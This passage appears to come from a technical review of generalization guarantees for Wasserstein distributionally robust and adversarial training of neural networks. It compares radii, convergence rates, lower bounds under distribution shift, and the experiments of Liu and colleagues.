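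If the ball around P_n contains P, the training objective is an upper bound on the true risk of every function at once. This requires no assumption about the network, but the radius must be large. Gao (2020) reports in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtained a radius of order n^(−1/max(2,m)), where m is the dimension of the whole data point (d + 1 in regression). They used a theorem by Fournier and Guillin on the distance between an empirical distribution and the distribution it was sampled from.

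A volume argument shows why the dimension matters. Let P be uniform on a unit cube of dimension m, with distance measured by the largest coordinate. The points within r of some observation fill a volume of at most n·(2r)^m. Every transport plan from P to P_n must carry all the mass to observations, so

W_k(P, P_n) ≥ W_1(P, P_n) ≥ (m/(m + 1))·½·n^(−1/m).

With ten inputs, one response and a million observations, the right-hand side is 0.13. This holds for every possible sample. Halving the 0.13 takes about 2,000 times as many observations.

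In low dimension, the order k determines the scale instead. Suppose half of the mass is at 0 and half at 1. In a sample of a million, the share at 1 is typically off by about 0.0005, and this excess mass must be moved a distance of 1. The distance W_k between the sample and the true distribution is therefore about 0.0005 at order 1, 0.022 at order 2 and 0.079 at order 3. For a sample of size n, it is of order n^(−1/(2k)).

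*Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* takes the containment route for transformers. It represents a training example as a pair of distributions, one over the tokens of the input sequence and one over those of the output, and rounds each pair to one of M grid points. Let D be the largest distance between grid points. No mass travels further than D, so W_1 is at most D times the total variation distance. The sample share of a grid point with probability p_i has standard deviation √(p_i(1 − p_i)/n). Summing these over the grid bounds the average distance by D·√M/(2√n). Replacing one example changes the distance by at most D/n, and a standard concentration inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

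W_1(P, P_n) ≤ D·√M/(2√n) + D·√(log(1/η)/(2n)).

If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the excess nominal risk of ordinary training on the grid is at most 2L times this radius. The paper proves the same bounds for the robust minimisers.

The first term shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2) for fixed M, but M grows with the dimension. Suppose there are only ten combinations of token position and token value, and the rounding uses multiples of one tenth. There are then 92,378 possible distributions and about 8.5 billion pairs, so the first term stays above D until n exceeds 2.1 billion. Refining the grid increases M further, because a grid of spacing h in m dimensions has about h^(−m) points. Balancing the rounding error h against √(M/n) gives a rate of n^(−1/(m+2)), which is an inference from the bound.

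### A radius that only has to cover the risk

For the training objective to exceed the true risk, the ball need not contain P. The opponent only has to add as much to the average loss as the sample understates it. For a single function whose loss has slope S, on a data space of diameter D, Hoeffding's inequality limits the understatement to

S·D·√(log(1/η)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − η. If the gap between worst-case and nominal risk is δ·S, the slope cancels, and a radius of D·√(log(1/η)/(2n)) is enough however steep the function is. With D = 2, a million observations and η = 0.05, that is 0.0024. The dimension does not appear.

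Gao extends this idea to orders between 1 and 2 and to whole classes of losses. The argument starts from a transportation-information inequality, which usually states that a distribution at W_k distance s from P has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least s²/τ from P, where τ is a constant that depends on P. For a sample average to fall short of the true risk by ε, the sample has to resemble a distribution whose expected loss is lower by ε. If the nearest such distribution is at distance s, the probability of this shortfall is at most exp(−n·s²/τ). A steeper loss varies more in the sample, but it also gives the opponent more to gain, so it does not need a larger s. To cover a whole class of losses, Gao uses covering numbers or a complexity measure restricted to functions of limited variation. The resulting radius is of order n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors, and the upper bound has an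 additional term of order 1/n.

Gao also describes a less demanding aim, which Blanchet and colleagues pursued. The ball only has to contain some distribution whose best rule is also best under P. In linear regression with squared loss, this requires correcting only a few averages. Shifting all the data by 1/√n can change an average by 1/√n in any dimension, so a radius of order n^(−1/2) is again enough. The result of Blanchet and colleagues is asymptotic, with the dimension fixed as n grows.

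For linear quantile regression, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* proves the exact upper bound at every Wasserstein order, with a radius that scales as n^(−1/2) up to a logarithm. The data need only slightly more than two finite moments. The order does not matter because the quantile loss is nowhere flat. Moving every point by δ in the direction that enlarges its residual raises every loss by at least min(q, 1 − q)·δ times the slope of the residual, and even the ball of order ∞ allows this shift. The constant in the radius therefore contains the ratio of max(q, 1 − q) to min(q, 1 − q), which is 9 for the 90th percentile. The constant is also large in absolute terms. For the median with ten inputs, a fourth moment of 1, η = 0.05 and a million observations, the formula gives a radius of 3.8, which is more than the typical size of the data.

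Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, prove an exact upper bound for general continuous losses, including those with kinks. Their proof works with the dual variable γ. For every γ at or above some floor γ_low,

γ·δ^k + E_{P_n}[φ_γ] ≥ γ·(δ^k − A_n) + E_P[φ_γ],

where A_n is the largest value of (E_P[φ_γ] − E_{P_n}[φ_γ])/γ over all losses in the class and all such γ. Minimising both sides over γ gives

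R_{P_n,k}(f;δ) ≥ R_{P,k}(f;δ′), with δ′^k = δ^k − A_n.

The estimation error thus reduces the effective radius instead of adding to the risk. With high probability, A_n is at most A/√n for a constant A, so the true risk is below the training objective once δ^k exceeds A/√n. The hard step is to show that γ has a single positive lower bound across all losses, even though its optimal value can jump as the loss changes.

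Le and Malick measure the ball by transport cost, so their radius of order n^(−1/2) bounds δ^k, and δ is of order n^(−1/(2k)). For A = 1 and a million observations, δ is 0.001 for k = 1, 0.032 for k = 2 and 0.1 for k = 3. They report that Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick had proved a similar result for the squared distance, where δ is of order n^(−1/4), but only for differentiable losses and under further conditions.

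The slower rate at higher orders is sometimes unavoidable. One example is the earlier distribution, with mass split evenly between 0 and 1, and a loss that is 0 up to 0.4, rises to 1 at 0.6 and stays there. Half of all samples have too few points at 1, typically by a share of 0.0005 of the sample. Making up for this shortfall requires moving the same share of mass from 0 to 0.6, which takes a radius of 0.0003 at order 1, 0.013 at order 2 and 0.048 at order 3.

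A smaller radius is enough when the loss has a nonzero slope at the data. For a loss of constant slope S, the optimal γ at small radii is S/(k·δ^(k−1)), far above any fixed lower bound. Substituting this into the condition on δ^k gives a radius of k/S times the estimation error, which is of order n^(−1/2) for every finite Wasserstein order k. These two calculations are inferences, and they reconcile the result of Le and Malick with those of Gao and of the quantile paper.

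The training objective also has an upper limit. Le and Malick show that it is at most R_{P,k}(f;δ″), with δ″^k = δ^k + A/√n. At the smallest permitted radius, the excess nominal risk of f̂ over any competitor g is then at most

S_g·(2A/√n)^(1/k),

where S_g is the slope of the loss of g alone. With S_g = A = 1 and a million observations, this is 0.002 at order 1, 0.045 at order 2 and 0.13 at order 3.

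### The critical radius

Too large a radius makes the robust problem degenerate. Le and Malick define a critical radius, which in terms of δ is

δ_crit = min over f of ( E[ (distance from Z to the nearest point where the loss of f is largest)^k ] )^(1/k).

At this radius the opponent can move all the mass to the peaks of at least one function's loss, so that function's worst-case risk equals its maximum loss, whatever the data look like. In the earlier example, with data uniform between 0 and 1 and loss 100 from the point 1 onward, the fragile rule's worst-case risk reaches this maximum at δ = 0.5 for order 1 and 0.58 for order 2. The earlier formula 100·√(2δ) also gives 100 at δ = 0.5.

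Le and Malick's theorem requires the critical radius δ_crit to be positive. A class that contains a constant loss, such as the loss of the safe rule, has a critical radius of zero, so the theorem does not cover it, even though the upper bound is trivially true for a constant loss.

For networks under the absolute loss, the critical radius is easy to compute when the responses lie between −1 and 1 and the opponent may move them within that range. At any input the loss is largest at y = 1 or y = −1, so a data point has to travel at least 1 − |y| to reach a peak. For the network that always predicts zero, this distance is enough. Hence

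δ_crit = ( E[(1 − |Y|)^k] )^(1/k)

for every class that contains the zero function, whatever its width or steepness. Uniform responses give 0.5 at order 1 and 0.58 at order 2. With ten inputs, the radius that a ball needs to contain P is therefore already a sizeable fraction of the critical one. This formula is an inference from the definition.

The theorem also requires a large sample, n > 16·(A + B)²/δ_crit^(2k), where B is another constant of the class. If the largest loss, the entropy integral and γ_low all equal 1, then A is about 293 and B about 108 at 95% confidence. With δ_crit = 0.5 at order 1, the theorem starts to apply at about 10 million observations. At that sample size, the smallest permitted radius is 0.09.

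Some algorithms make the opponent's problem easier to solve by smoothing it with an entropy penalty. Le and Malick also cover this case, but the transport cost budget must then exceed the average cost of the reference plan that defines the penalty. If that plan adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and the cost is half the squared distance, δ must be at least of order σ, regardless of the sample size.

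### What the results assume about networks

Le and Malick assume a closed and bounded data space, a bounded set of weights, and a loss that changes at a limited rate in both the data and the weights. The network may use ReLU units, max-pooling and similar components. For fixed W, L and K, the class NN(W, L, K) satisfies these conditions on bounded data once the rescaling described earlier has bounded its weights.

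In the bounds of Liu and colleagues, however, W and K grow with n. The constant A contains the entropy integral of the class, which is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters and hence to W at fixed depth. If γ_low stays fixed, the radius at order 1 scales as W/√n instead of 1/√n. Le and Malick leave open whether a dimension-free rate is possible for nonparametric classes.

A shorter argument, which is an inference, gives the same scale for the absolute loss. If the opponent may move responses freely, moving each one δ away from the prediction raises every loss by δ, whatever the order of the Wasserstein distance. A radius equal to D_n, the largest difference between average and expected loss over the class, therefore makes the training objective an upper bound on the expected loss of every network. For ten inputs, α = 2 and a million observations, the cap tuned for ordinary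 training is K = 346 and the width is also 346, which gives D_n = 0.35 up to constants and logarithms.

A radius this large does little harm to the risk under P. Let g be the approximating network and S_g its slope. For the absolute loss,

R_P(f̂) ≤ R_{P_n,k}(f̂;δ) ≤ R_{P_n,k}(g;δ) ≤ R_{P_n}(g) + δ·(S_g + 1).

At δ = D_n, the excess risk of f̂ over g is at most (S_g + 2)·D_n. The cap K affects this bound only through D_n, so the radius only multiplies the estimation error by a factor that depends on the slope of g. The δK term is a problem for the excess worst-case risk.

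### A radius set by a real shift

When the ball has to cover contamination or a change of population, the size of the shift determines δ. Theorem 4.2 of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, then bounds the excess nominal risk under any distribution P′ in the ball by the excess worst-case risk plus 4δ·Lip(ℓ). The constant 4 is correct at α = 1, where the class definition limits the slope of smooth competitors to 1. For α > 1, the safe constant is 2(d + 1), which allows for a slope of d.

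For α = 2 the largest slope can be computed exactly. Along a direction in which all coordinates change at unit speed, the slope of f changes at a rate of at most d. If the slope is S at some point, f must rise by at least S²/(2d) before that point and by at least as much after it. Since f lies between −1 and 1, S²/d ≤ 2, so S ≤ √(2d). Some functions of the sum of the coordinates attain this slope when d ≥ 2. A valid constant is therefore 2(√(2d) + 1), which is 10.9 for ten inputs.

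The printed constant is too small, as an example shows. Under P, let X be the centre of the cube with every coordinate shifted by δ, all up or all down with equal probability. Let Y be v if the shift is up and −v if it is down. The opponent can move both inputs to the centre and both responses δ further from zero. The input then gives no information about the response, so under the absolute loss every function has worst-case risk at least v + δ. The zero function attains this value, so its excess worst-case risk is zero.

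Now let P′ move the inputs and the responses outward by δ each. If v is chosen so that the two new points lie on the graph of the steepest smooth function, that function has zero risk under P′. The zero function has a risk of v + δ, which for small δ is close to 2√(2d)·δ. This exceeds the theorem's bound of 4δ for every d ≥ 3, so the theorem fails. For ten inputs the risk is about 8.9δ, more than twice the bound. At a realistic radius of δ = 0.1 with ten inputs, the conversion can add 1.1, about as much as the whole excess risk of predicting zero.

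### Flipped labels and the order k

Classification with mislabelled data is an example of how the order k affects the radius. Liu and colleagues consider labels 1 and −1 and train the network on a margin loss φ(f(X)·Y), such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − f(X)·Y). Their Proposition 5.6 shows that, for every P′ in the ball, the excess probability of misclassification has the same bound, up to a constant, as the excess risk in regression with Lipschitz losses and K chosen from n. The result requires a calibration condition, under which a small excess margin loss implies few extra errors. The hinge loss satisfies this condition.

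The proposition also makes the strong assumption that some smooth function attains the lowest possible margin loss under P′. For the hinge loss, the best prediction is the more likely label, 1 or −1, so such a function can change from −1 to 1 only in a region without data or with evenly split labels. By the slope argument above, a function with α = 2 needs a distance of at least √(8/d) to make this change. With fewer than eight inputs, this distance exceeds the side of the unit cube, so the assumption can hold only if one label is at least as likely as the other everywhere.

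Corollary 5.7 applies the result to labels that are wrong with probability ξ. Correcting a label moves a mass of at most ξ by a distance of 2, so the clean distribution lies within

(ξ·2^k)^(1/k) = 2ξ^(1/k)

of the contaminated one. With 1% of the labels wrong, the required radius is 0.02 at order 1, 0.2 at order 2 and 0.43 at order 3. The bound itself does not depend on k, so a higher order only raises δ. For ten inputs, α = 2 and a million observations, the threshold below which the radius leaves the rate unchanged is n^(−1/2) = 0.001. At order 1 this allows 500 wrong labels in a million. At order 2 it allows a quarter of one label.

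The ball is larger than this kind of error requires, because it also contains distributions with shifted inputs. If the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, flipping a label changes the hinge loss by at most 2. The clean and contaminated risks of any network then differ by at most 2ξ, and the excess hinge risk of any fitted network differs between the two distributions by at most 4ξ, or 0.04. These bounds don't depend on K or k, and they also hold for ordinary training.

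A different transport cost can keep the gap between worst-case and nominal risk small even when the ball includes label flips. Le and Malick allow a cost equal to the distance between the inputs plus a constant κ if the label changes. At order 1 with κ = 2/K, the ball needs a radius of 2ξ/K to include flipping a share ξ of the labels. The loss rises by at most K per unit of this cost, so the gap at that radius is at most 2ξ, or 0.02 for ξ = 0.01. Both the radius and the bound are inferences from the definitions.

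### The radii compared for ten inputs

The table gives the network bound for Lipschitz losses at these radii, with d = 10, α = 2, a million observations, all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored. The third column uses the cap K = 346, and the last column gives the smallest sum of the estimation, approximation and radius terms over all caps K ≥ 1. A sum near or above 1 is uninformative, because predicting zero does about as well.

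| Aim and order | Radius δ | δK at K = 346 | Smallest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Upper bound on the risk, fixed class, k = 1 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 1% flipped labels, k = 1 | 0.02 | 6.9 | 0.85 |
| Upper bound by transport cost, k = 2 | 0.032 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Upper bound by transport cost, k = 3 | 0.1 | 35 | 1.08 |
| 1% flipped labels, k = 2 | 0.2 | 69 | 1.20 |
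| Ball contains P, k = 1 | 0.28 | 98 | 1.29 |

The bound stays close to its value for ordinary training only with the order-1 radius for a fixed class. Once the cap is re-tuned, the sum stays below 1 up to a radius of about 0.06, which is large enough to cover the 1% of flipped labels at order 1 but not at order 2. If the ball is large enough to contain P, the bound is vacuous.

If the upper bound has to hold for a network class that grows with n, the radius W/√n depends on the cap K. At K = 346, the radius is 0.35 and δK is about 120. At K ≈ 8, the radius falls to 0.008 and the sum to 0.76, so the bound remains informative, but only for a much smaller network class.

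Whether the order-1 radius for a fixed class is below the threshold depends on the smoothness α. The two coincide at α = 2. At α = 4 the threshold is 0.0015, slightly above n^(−1/2), but at α = 1 it is 0.0007 and the radius exceeds it. Liu and colleagues call their threshold non-trivial compared with the radii that upper-bound guarantees require. That is true for fixed classes and fairly smooth targets, but not for a class whose width grows as their theorem prescribes.

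When the shift is real, the bound must also include a term for the conversion to the clean distribution. In a regression problem with a shift of 0.02 and ten inputs, this term is at most 10.9 × 0.02 = 0.22, which raises the sum from 0.85 to above 1. The bound through the dual variable on a bounded data space has no δK term, so its sum stays at 0.53 for every radius, and the conversion brings it to 0.75.

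## How the rates compare with the best possible

The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can guarantee that its error shrinks for every target function in the class. Stone showed in 1982 that this rate is n^(−2α/(d+2α)) for ordinary regression with α-smooth targets and squared error. Neural networks without a Lipschitz cap attain it up to logarithmic factors. The table compares this rate with the rates for capped networks. Its last three columns give the exponent of 1/n for input dimension d = 10. The robust rates hold for radii below the thresholds derived earlier.

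| Result | Loss | Rate | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, ordinary regression | Squared | n^(−2α/(d+2α)) | 0.167 | 0.286 | 0.444 |
| Jiao and colleagues, ordinary regression, capped networks | Squared | n^(−α/(d+2α+1)) | 0.077 | 0.133 | 0.211 |
| Liu and colleagues, robust regression, capped networks | Squared | n^(−2α/(2d+5α)) | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Liu and colleagues, robust regression, capped networks | Lipschitz | n^(−α/(2d+3α)) | 0.043 | 0.077 | 0.125 |

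At α = 2, halving the squared error takes 11 times as many observations at the minimax rate and 181 times as many at either squared-loss rate for capped networks. Halving the excess risk at the Lipschitz rate takes about 8,200 times as many.

The rate of Jiao and colleagues is for the squared loss, since balancing a squared approximation error of K^(−2α/(d+1)) against an estimation error of K/√n gives its exponent. Liu and colleagues compare it with their rate for Lipschitz losses, which makes robust regression look slower than it is. Under the same loss, the ordinary and robust rates coincide at α = 2 in every dimension. The robust rate is slightly faster for rougher targets and slightly slower for smoother ones, because one proof counts parameters and the other uses weight norms. The published rates therefore give no evidence that robustness slows convergence at small radii.

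The minimax rate for squared error is an unfair comparison for the Lipschitz row because, without further conditions on the noise, the excess risk under a Lipschitz loss can grow in proportion to the distance from the target instead of its square. Ordinary training over the smooth class itself, which has no approximation error, is a fairer comparison. Its excess nominal risk shrinks at the rate n^(−min(1/2, α/d)), up to a logarithm when d = 2α. For d = 10 and α = 2, the exponent is 0.2, still well above 0.077.

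### What the cap costs and what the proof costs

The rates for capped networks are slower because the approximation theorem needs a large norm product and the proof bounds the estimation error by W/√n. In ordinary regression with the squared loss, a sharper bound of order W²/n is standard. Functions close to the target have nearly the same loss at every data point, so the difference in their average losses can be estimated more accurately. The next table gives the exponents for each combination of approximation and estimation bounds, with d = 10, α = 2, δ = 0 and fixed depth, ignoring logarithms. These exponents are inferred from the published bounds.

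| Networks | Squared loss, estimation error W²/n | Squared loss, estimation error W/√n | Lipschitz loss, estimation error W/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a cap | 0.286 | 0.222 | 0.143 |
| With a cap | 0.154 | 0.133 | 0.077 |

Under the squared loss, most of the drop in the rate exponent comes from the approximation theorem for capped networks. With the sharper estimation bound, introducing the cap lowers the exponent from 0.286 to 0.154. Using the cruder estimation bound instead lowers it further, to 0.133.

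But the cap itself may not be to blame. For d > 2α, Jiao and colleagues proved only that the approximation error cannot shrink faster than K^(−2α/(d−2α)) at fixed depth, and their construction is far from this limit. Suppose that some better construction reached it. Balancing its square against the norm-based estimation error K/√n gives

K = n^((d−2α)/(2(d+2α))) and a rate of n^(−2α/(d+2α)),

which is exactly the minimax rate. For ten inputs, α = 2 and a million observations, the cap would then be about 19 instead of the 158 that the squared-loss theorem prescribes, and the radius term δK would shrink by the same factor of eight. Whether capped networks must be slower than uncapped ones therefore depends on an open question in approximation theory.

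### Attacks on the inputs alone

If the opponent at order ∞ must leave the responses alone, the worst-case risk becomes the adversarial risk, which adversarial training minimises on the sample. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk Under Misspecified Models*, bound the excess of this risk for capped networks that adversarial training fits. The data must be bounded, and the attacked inputs must stay in the unit cube. For Lipschitz losses, their bound is, up to logarithms,

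δK/n + WL/√n + n^(−min(1/2, α/d)) + K^(−α/(d+1)).

The attack size δ enters the bound only through the term δK/n. With ten inputs, α = 2, a million observations and K = 346, this term is at most 0.00035, because attacks inside the unit cube have size at most 1. In a later paper by the same authors, the bound on the excess worst-case risk has δK instead, which is about 35 for an attack of size 0.1.

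Replacing the possible positions of each input with a grid of spacing δ/n gives a term of the form δK/n. A network changes by at most δK/n between neighbouring grid points, and the extra points raise the covering bound only logarithmically. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft had already used an enlarged set of training points to bound the complexity of adversarial losses. Like the proofs that use the dual variable, this approach compares the adversarial risks around P and P_n directly, so it avoids the extra error from going through the nominal risk.

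For the squared loss, the 2023 paper improves the rate to n^(−2α/(2d+5α)), but the bound again includes the term δK. If the data are bounded and the outputs are clipped, the squared loss is also Lipschitz in the prediction, so the general bound applies too. In the example above, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the specialised bound is 0.16 + 158·δ and the general bound is 0.35, so the general bound is smaller when δ is above about 0.0012.

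In the same paper, Liu and colleagues bound the excess nominal risk of the adversarially trained network by n^(−α/(2d+3α)) + δ. They conclude that robustness can hurt accuracy, but acknowledge that a complete analysis needs lower bounds.

Lower bounds exist for a related error. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, study the largest value of |f̂(x′) − f(x)| over all inputs x and all attacked positions x′. This error cannot be zero even when f is known. The best prediction at each x′ is the midpoint between the largest and smallest values of f among the inputs that the attack could have moved there, which leaves an error of half the largest variation of f within the attack's reach. The minimax error is of the same order as the sum of this unavoidable error and the minimax error without an attack. To attain it, one computes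 an ordinary estimate that is accurate at every input, then predicts the midpoint of that estimate's largest and smallest values within reach.

For the mean squared error under attack, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, prove that the minimax rate for α ≥ 1 is

n^(−2α/(d+2α)) + δ².

The attack does not worsen the best possible rate up to δ = n^(−α/(d+2α)), which is 0.14 for ten inputs, α = 2 and a million observations. The threshold in the squared-loss theorem for robust networks is 0.001. An optimal estimator divides the cube into cells and fits one polynomial per cell to the nearby data. The side of each cell is of order δ or n^(−1/(d+2α)), whichever is larger, so a strong enough attack requires larger cells.

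This δ² does not carry over to the excess adversarial risk, because Peng and Yang's error includes error that no function can avoid. Suppose f(x) = x, with one uniform input and no noise. An attacked input at t may have come from t − δ or t + δ, and the squared errors of any single prediction on these two inputs average at least δ². Apart from edge effects, every function therefore has an adversarial squared error of at least δ². Since f itself attains this minimum, its excess is practically zero.

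*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) analyses the minimax risk under attack of estimators that pass through every observation. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the first paper's finding as an inherent loss of robustness. The reason, roughly, is that the error of such a fit at a training input equals the noise in that observation, so once δ exceeds the typical distance to the nearest training input, of order n^(−1/d), the attacker can reach a noisy observation from almost anywhere. With two-dimensional inputs and a million observations, that distance is about 0.001.

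### Shifts that no sample reveals

When δ has to cover a real shift, a lower bound follows from moving every response by the same amount. Suppose that the sample comes from P, with regression function f0, and that the population of interest has all responses either higher by δ or lower by δ. Both populations lie within W_k distance δ of P for every order k, and the sample gives no hint which one is the right one. Their regression functions are f0 + δ and f0 − δ. For any estimate f̂, write a = f̂(x) − f0(x). Then

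½·(a − δ)² + ½·(a + δ)² = a² + δ² ≥ δ².

Averaging over x and over samples shows that, for any method and sample size, the mean squared error is at least δ² in one of the two cases. Under the absolute loss without noise, the same argument gives a lower bound of δ, since |a − δ| + |a + δ| ≥ 2δ.

The lower bound is stronger if the opponent moves the inputs as well as the responses. Suppose f0 rises with slope 1 in one coordinate. Raising this coordinate by δ and lowering the response by δ lowers the regression function by 2δ, and the opposite move raises it by 2δ. The squared error is then at least 4δ² in one of the two cases, apart from a correction at the edges of the cube.

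Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, work out the exact minimax risk in simpler problems under shifts of size δ in W_2. In one of these problems the statistician estimates a mean in p dimensions from n observations, each with total variance at most pσ². If the shift moves all observations by one fixed amount, the smallest possible squared error is

δ² + pσ²/n.

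If the opponent sees the whole sample and coordinates the moves, the smallest possible error rises to

(δ + σ·√(p/n))².

The worst coordinated shift pushes the sample mean further in the direction of its existing error. With p = σ = 1, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the two values are 0.02 and 0.04. The ordinary sample mean attains both exactly at every δ, and least squares does the same for the prediction error in linear regression with fixed inputs. Under Huber's contamination, however, a few arbitrary outliers can make the sample mean very inaccurate.

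Their nonparametric example has one input at evenly spaced points and Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the opponent may change only the responses. The total shift of the vector of n responses is at most √n·δ in W_2, which amounts to a root mean square of δ per response. For α-smooth targets, Chao and Dobriban show that the squared error of any method is at least of the order of the larger of

δ² and (n/σ²)^(−2α/(2α+1)).

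The proof of the δ² part repeats the two-shift argument with constant functions equal to 1 and 1 + 2δ, which the opponent makes indistinguishable by shifting both to 1 + δ. The clean target must be smooth, which rules out the striped populations described earlier, where a tiny shift makes the regression function jump.

Ordinary piecewise polynomial least squares attains this lower bound at the observed inputs, up to constants. It divides the input range into about n^(1/(2α+1)) equal intervals and fits a separate polynomial on each. The fitted values are a projection of the responses, and a projection cannot enlarge a change in the responses, so the shift adds at most δ to the root mean squared error. The mean squared error is at most (δ + C·n^(−α/(2α+1)))² for some constant C. This bound is an inference from the paper's general triangle inequality. When only the responses are contaminated,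 an optimal rate therefore does not require robust training.

### δ² against δK

In Liu and colleagues' squared-loss theorem, the radius term is δK up to logarithmic factors, while the two-shift argument gives a lower bound of only δ². With ten inputs, α = 2, a million observations and δ = 0.01, δK is 1.6 and δ² is 0.0001. However, δK is part of an upper bound on the excess worst-case risk, whereas δ² is a lower bound on the error in a shifted population.

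Linear regression suggests that δ² is nearer the truth for the fitted function. Let Y = β0·X + noise, where X has mean zero and variance 1, the noise has variance σ², and β0 is positive. In the limit of a very large sample, the robust method of order 2 minimises

√((β0 − β)² + σ²) + δ·|β|

over the slope β, by the closed formula given earlier. Setting the derivative to zero gives β0 − β = σδ/√(1 − δ²), as long as this is smaller than β0. The excess nominal risk is therefore σ²δ²/(1 − δ²). With σ = 1 and δ = 0.1 it is 0.0101.

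Liu and colleagues give no lower bound that matches δK. In 2025, Peng and Yang observed that the upper bounds for adversarial training derived from distributionally robust optimisation still had no corresponding lower bounds. Duchi and colleagues proved minimax lower bounds for a distributionally robust loss in 2023, but according to Peng and Yang, this loss, a product of the response and the parameter, does not fit ordinary regression.

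For Lipschitz losses on a bounded data space, no lower bound of order δK can hold, because the dual-variable argument gives an upper bound with no radius term. For the absolute loss with Wasserstein order 1, the following inference leads to nearly the same conclusion when the opponent may move data anywhere.

For every function with values between −1 and 1, such as a network clipped at 1, the worst-case risk falls by at most 2δ if the opponent may not move any input by more than 1, with no such limit on responses. We can make any plan of the full opponent meet this limit by leaving the input in place wherever the plan moves it by more than 1, while keeping the new response. This does not increase the mean distance. Because the mean distance is at most δ, the change affects a mass of at most δ, and it alters the loss there by at most 2.

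The proof through the dual variable works for the weaker opponent. It can move inputs only within a cube of side 3, where networks still approximate smooth functions at the same rate. Its optimal price γ is at least 1, because moving a response away from the prediction always gains 1 per unit of distance. At such prices φ_{γ,f}(z) − |y| lies between −1 and 1, so the unbounded responses do no harm. Switching between the opponents costs 2δ for f̂ and 2δ for the approximating network g. The excess worst-case risk is then at most

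4δ + C·( √(W²L·log(KL)/n) + K^(−α/(d+1)) )

for some constant C. With ten inputs, α = 2, a million observations and δ = 0.02, the radius term is 0.08, compared with 6.9 for δK.

The argument fails for the squared loss because cancelling a move can change the squared error by an amount that grows with the response. On an unbounded space, the argument therefore does not settle whether the excess worst-case risk under the squared loss can be of order δK.

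## What the experiments measure

Liu and colleagues test the robust method on simulated regression data, simulated classification data and images of handwritten digits. The experiments measure prediction error or accuracy on specific test distributions, whereas the main theorems bound the excess worst-case risk over a whole ball of distributions.

### Regression with shifted data

The regression simulation has 10 covariates and 1,000 training points. The network has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and a Lipschitz cap of 10. Cross-validation picks the radius between 0 and 0.25, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions. Some training points are shifted, and shifted points are twice as common in the perturbed test data. The table gives the errors under the squared loss.

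| Setting | Ordinary training | Robust training | Reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.088 | 0.973 | 0.115 | 10.6% |
| 25% shift, perturbed test data | 1.555 | 1.377 | 0.178 | 11.4% |

Robust training has the lower error in both rows, but about two thirds of its advantage under shift is already there without shift. From the first row to the second, the error rises by 43% for ordinary training and 42% for robust training. If robust training mainly protected against shifted data, its error should rise clearly less than that of ordinary training.

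Regularisation is a simpler explanation for most of the gain. The network has 1,024 weights and biases, about one per training point, so ordinary training can fit noise. Robust training adds a slope penalty, which reduces overfitting even when the test and training data come from the same distribution.

Tuning also favours the robust method. Ordinary training is the case δ = 0, at the end of the range that cross-validation searches, so the robust method with a tuned radius should rarely do much worse than ordinary training. A fairer comparison would also tune a penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, for ordinary training.

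Cross-validation also scores each radius on held-out training data, where shifted points are half as common as in the perturbed test data. So it estimates the radius that predicts best in the training population, which may be too small for the shifted one. Suppose a share p of the training points and 2p of the test points are shifted, each by a distance D. The two populations are then within D·p^(1/k) of each other in order-k Wasserstein distance. For p = 0.25, this bound is D/4 at order 1 and D/2 at order 2, so the largest radius in the search is sure to cover shifts of up to 1 at order 1 and 0.5 at order 2.

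The simulation is also far outside the range where the theorem is informative. With constants set to 1, the cap in the squared-loss theorem for α = 2 is about 12.6 at this sample size, close to the 10 used in the simulation. But the approximation theorem requires a depth of at least 10, while this network has three hidden layers. For a width of 32, the estimation term is about 3.2 even without its factor of (log n)², already larger than the errors in the table. The threshold below which the radius leaves the rate unchanged is 0.032, an eighth of the largest radius in the search.

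### Searching for the worst case

The worst-case risk of a network has no closed form, so training alternates between perturbing the data and updating the weights. The algorithm in Liu and colleagues' appendix first perturbs the covariates using half of the radius δ, then the responses using the other half.

For the covariates, it uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which maximises a function over a constrained set by repeated linear approximation. At each step, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, finds the allowed perturbation that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it. For a network, this gives a strong perturbation but not necessarily the worst one.

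The worst-case shifts are easier to find for the responses, because moving a response away from its prediction always raises the loss. Under the squared loss and Wasserstein order 2, the shift of each response that raises the loss most is proportional to its residual.

Splitting the radius makes the opponent weaker than the one in the theory. Liu and colleagues use the largest-coordinate distance in their proofs, so moving both an input and its response by δ counts as the same distance as moving only one of them by δ. Suppose the prediction has slope 10 everywhere and δ = 0.25. At order 2, the full opponent can raise the root mean squared residual by 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, but an opponent limited to 0.125 for the input and 0.125 for the response can raise it by only 1.375. A radius of 0.25 in the algorithm then has the effect of a radius of 0.125 in the theory. This calculation is an inference.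 The difference does not affect the comparison of test errors, because cross-validation tunes the radius, but it matters when comparing the chosen radii with a theoretical threshold.

### Flipped labels and handwritten digits

In the simulated classification problem, some of the training labels are wrong. As the share of wrong labels grows, the accuracy of ordinary training on clean test data rises from 77.2% to 81.3%. One would expect it to fall, because flipping labels at random with a probability below one half does not change which label is more likely at any input, but makes the more likely label harder to identify from the same number of observations.

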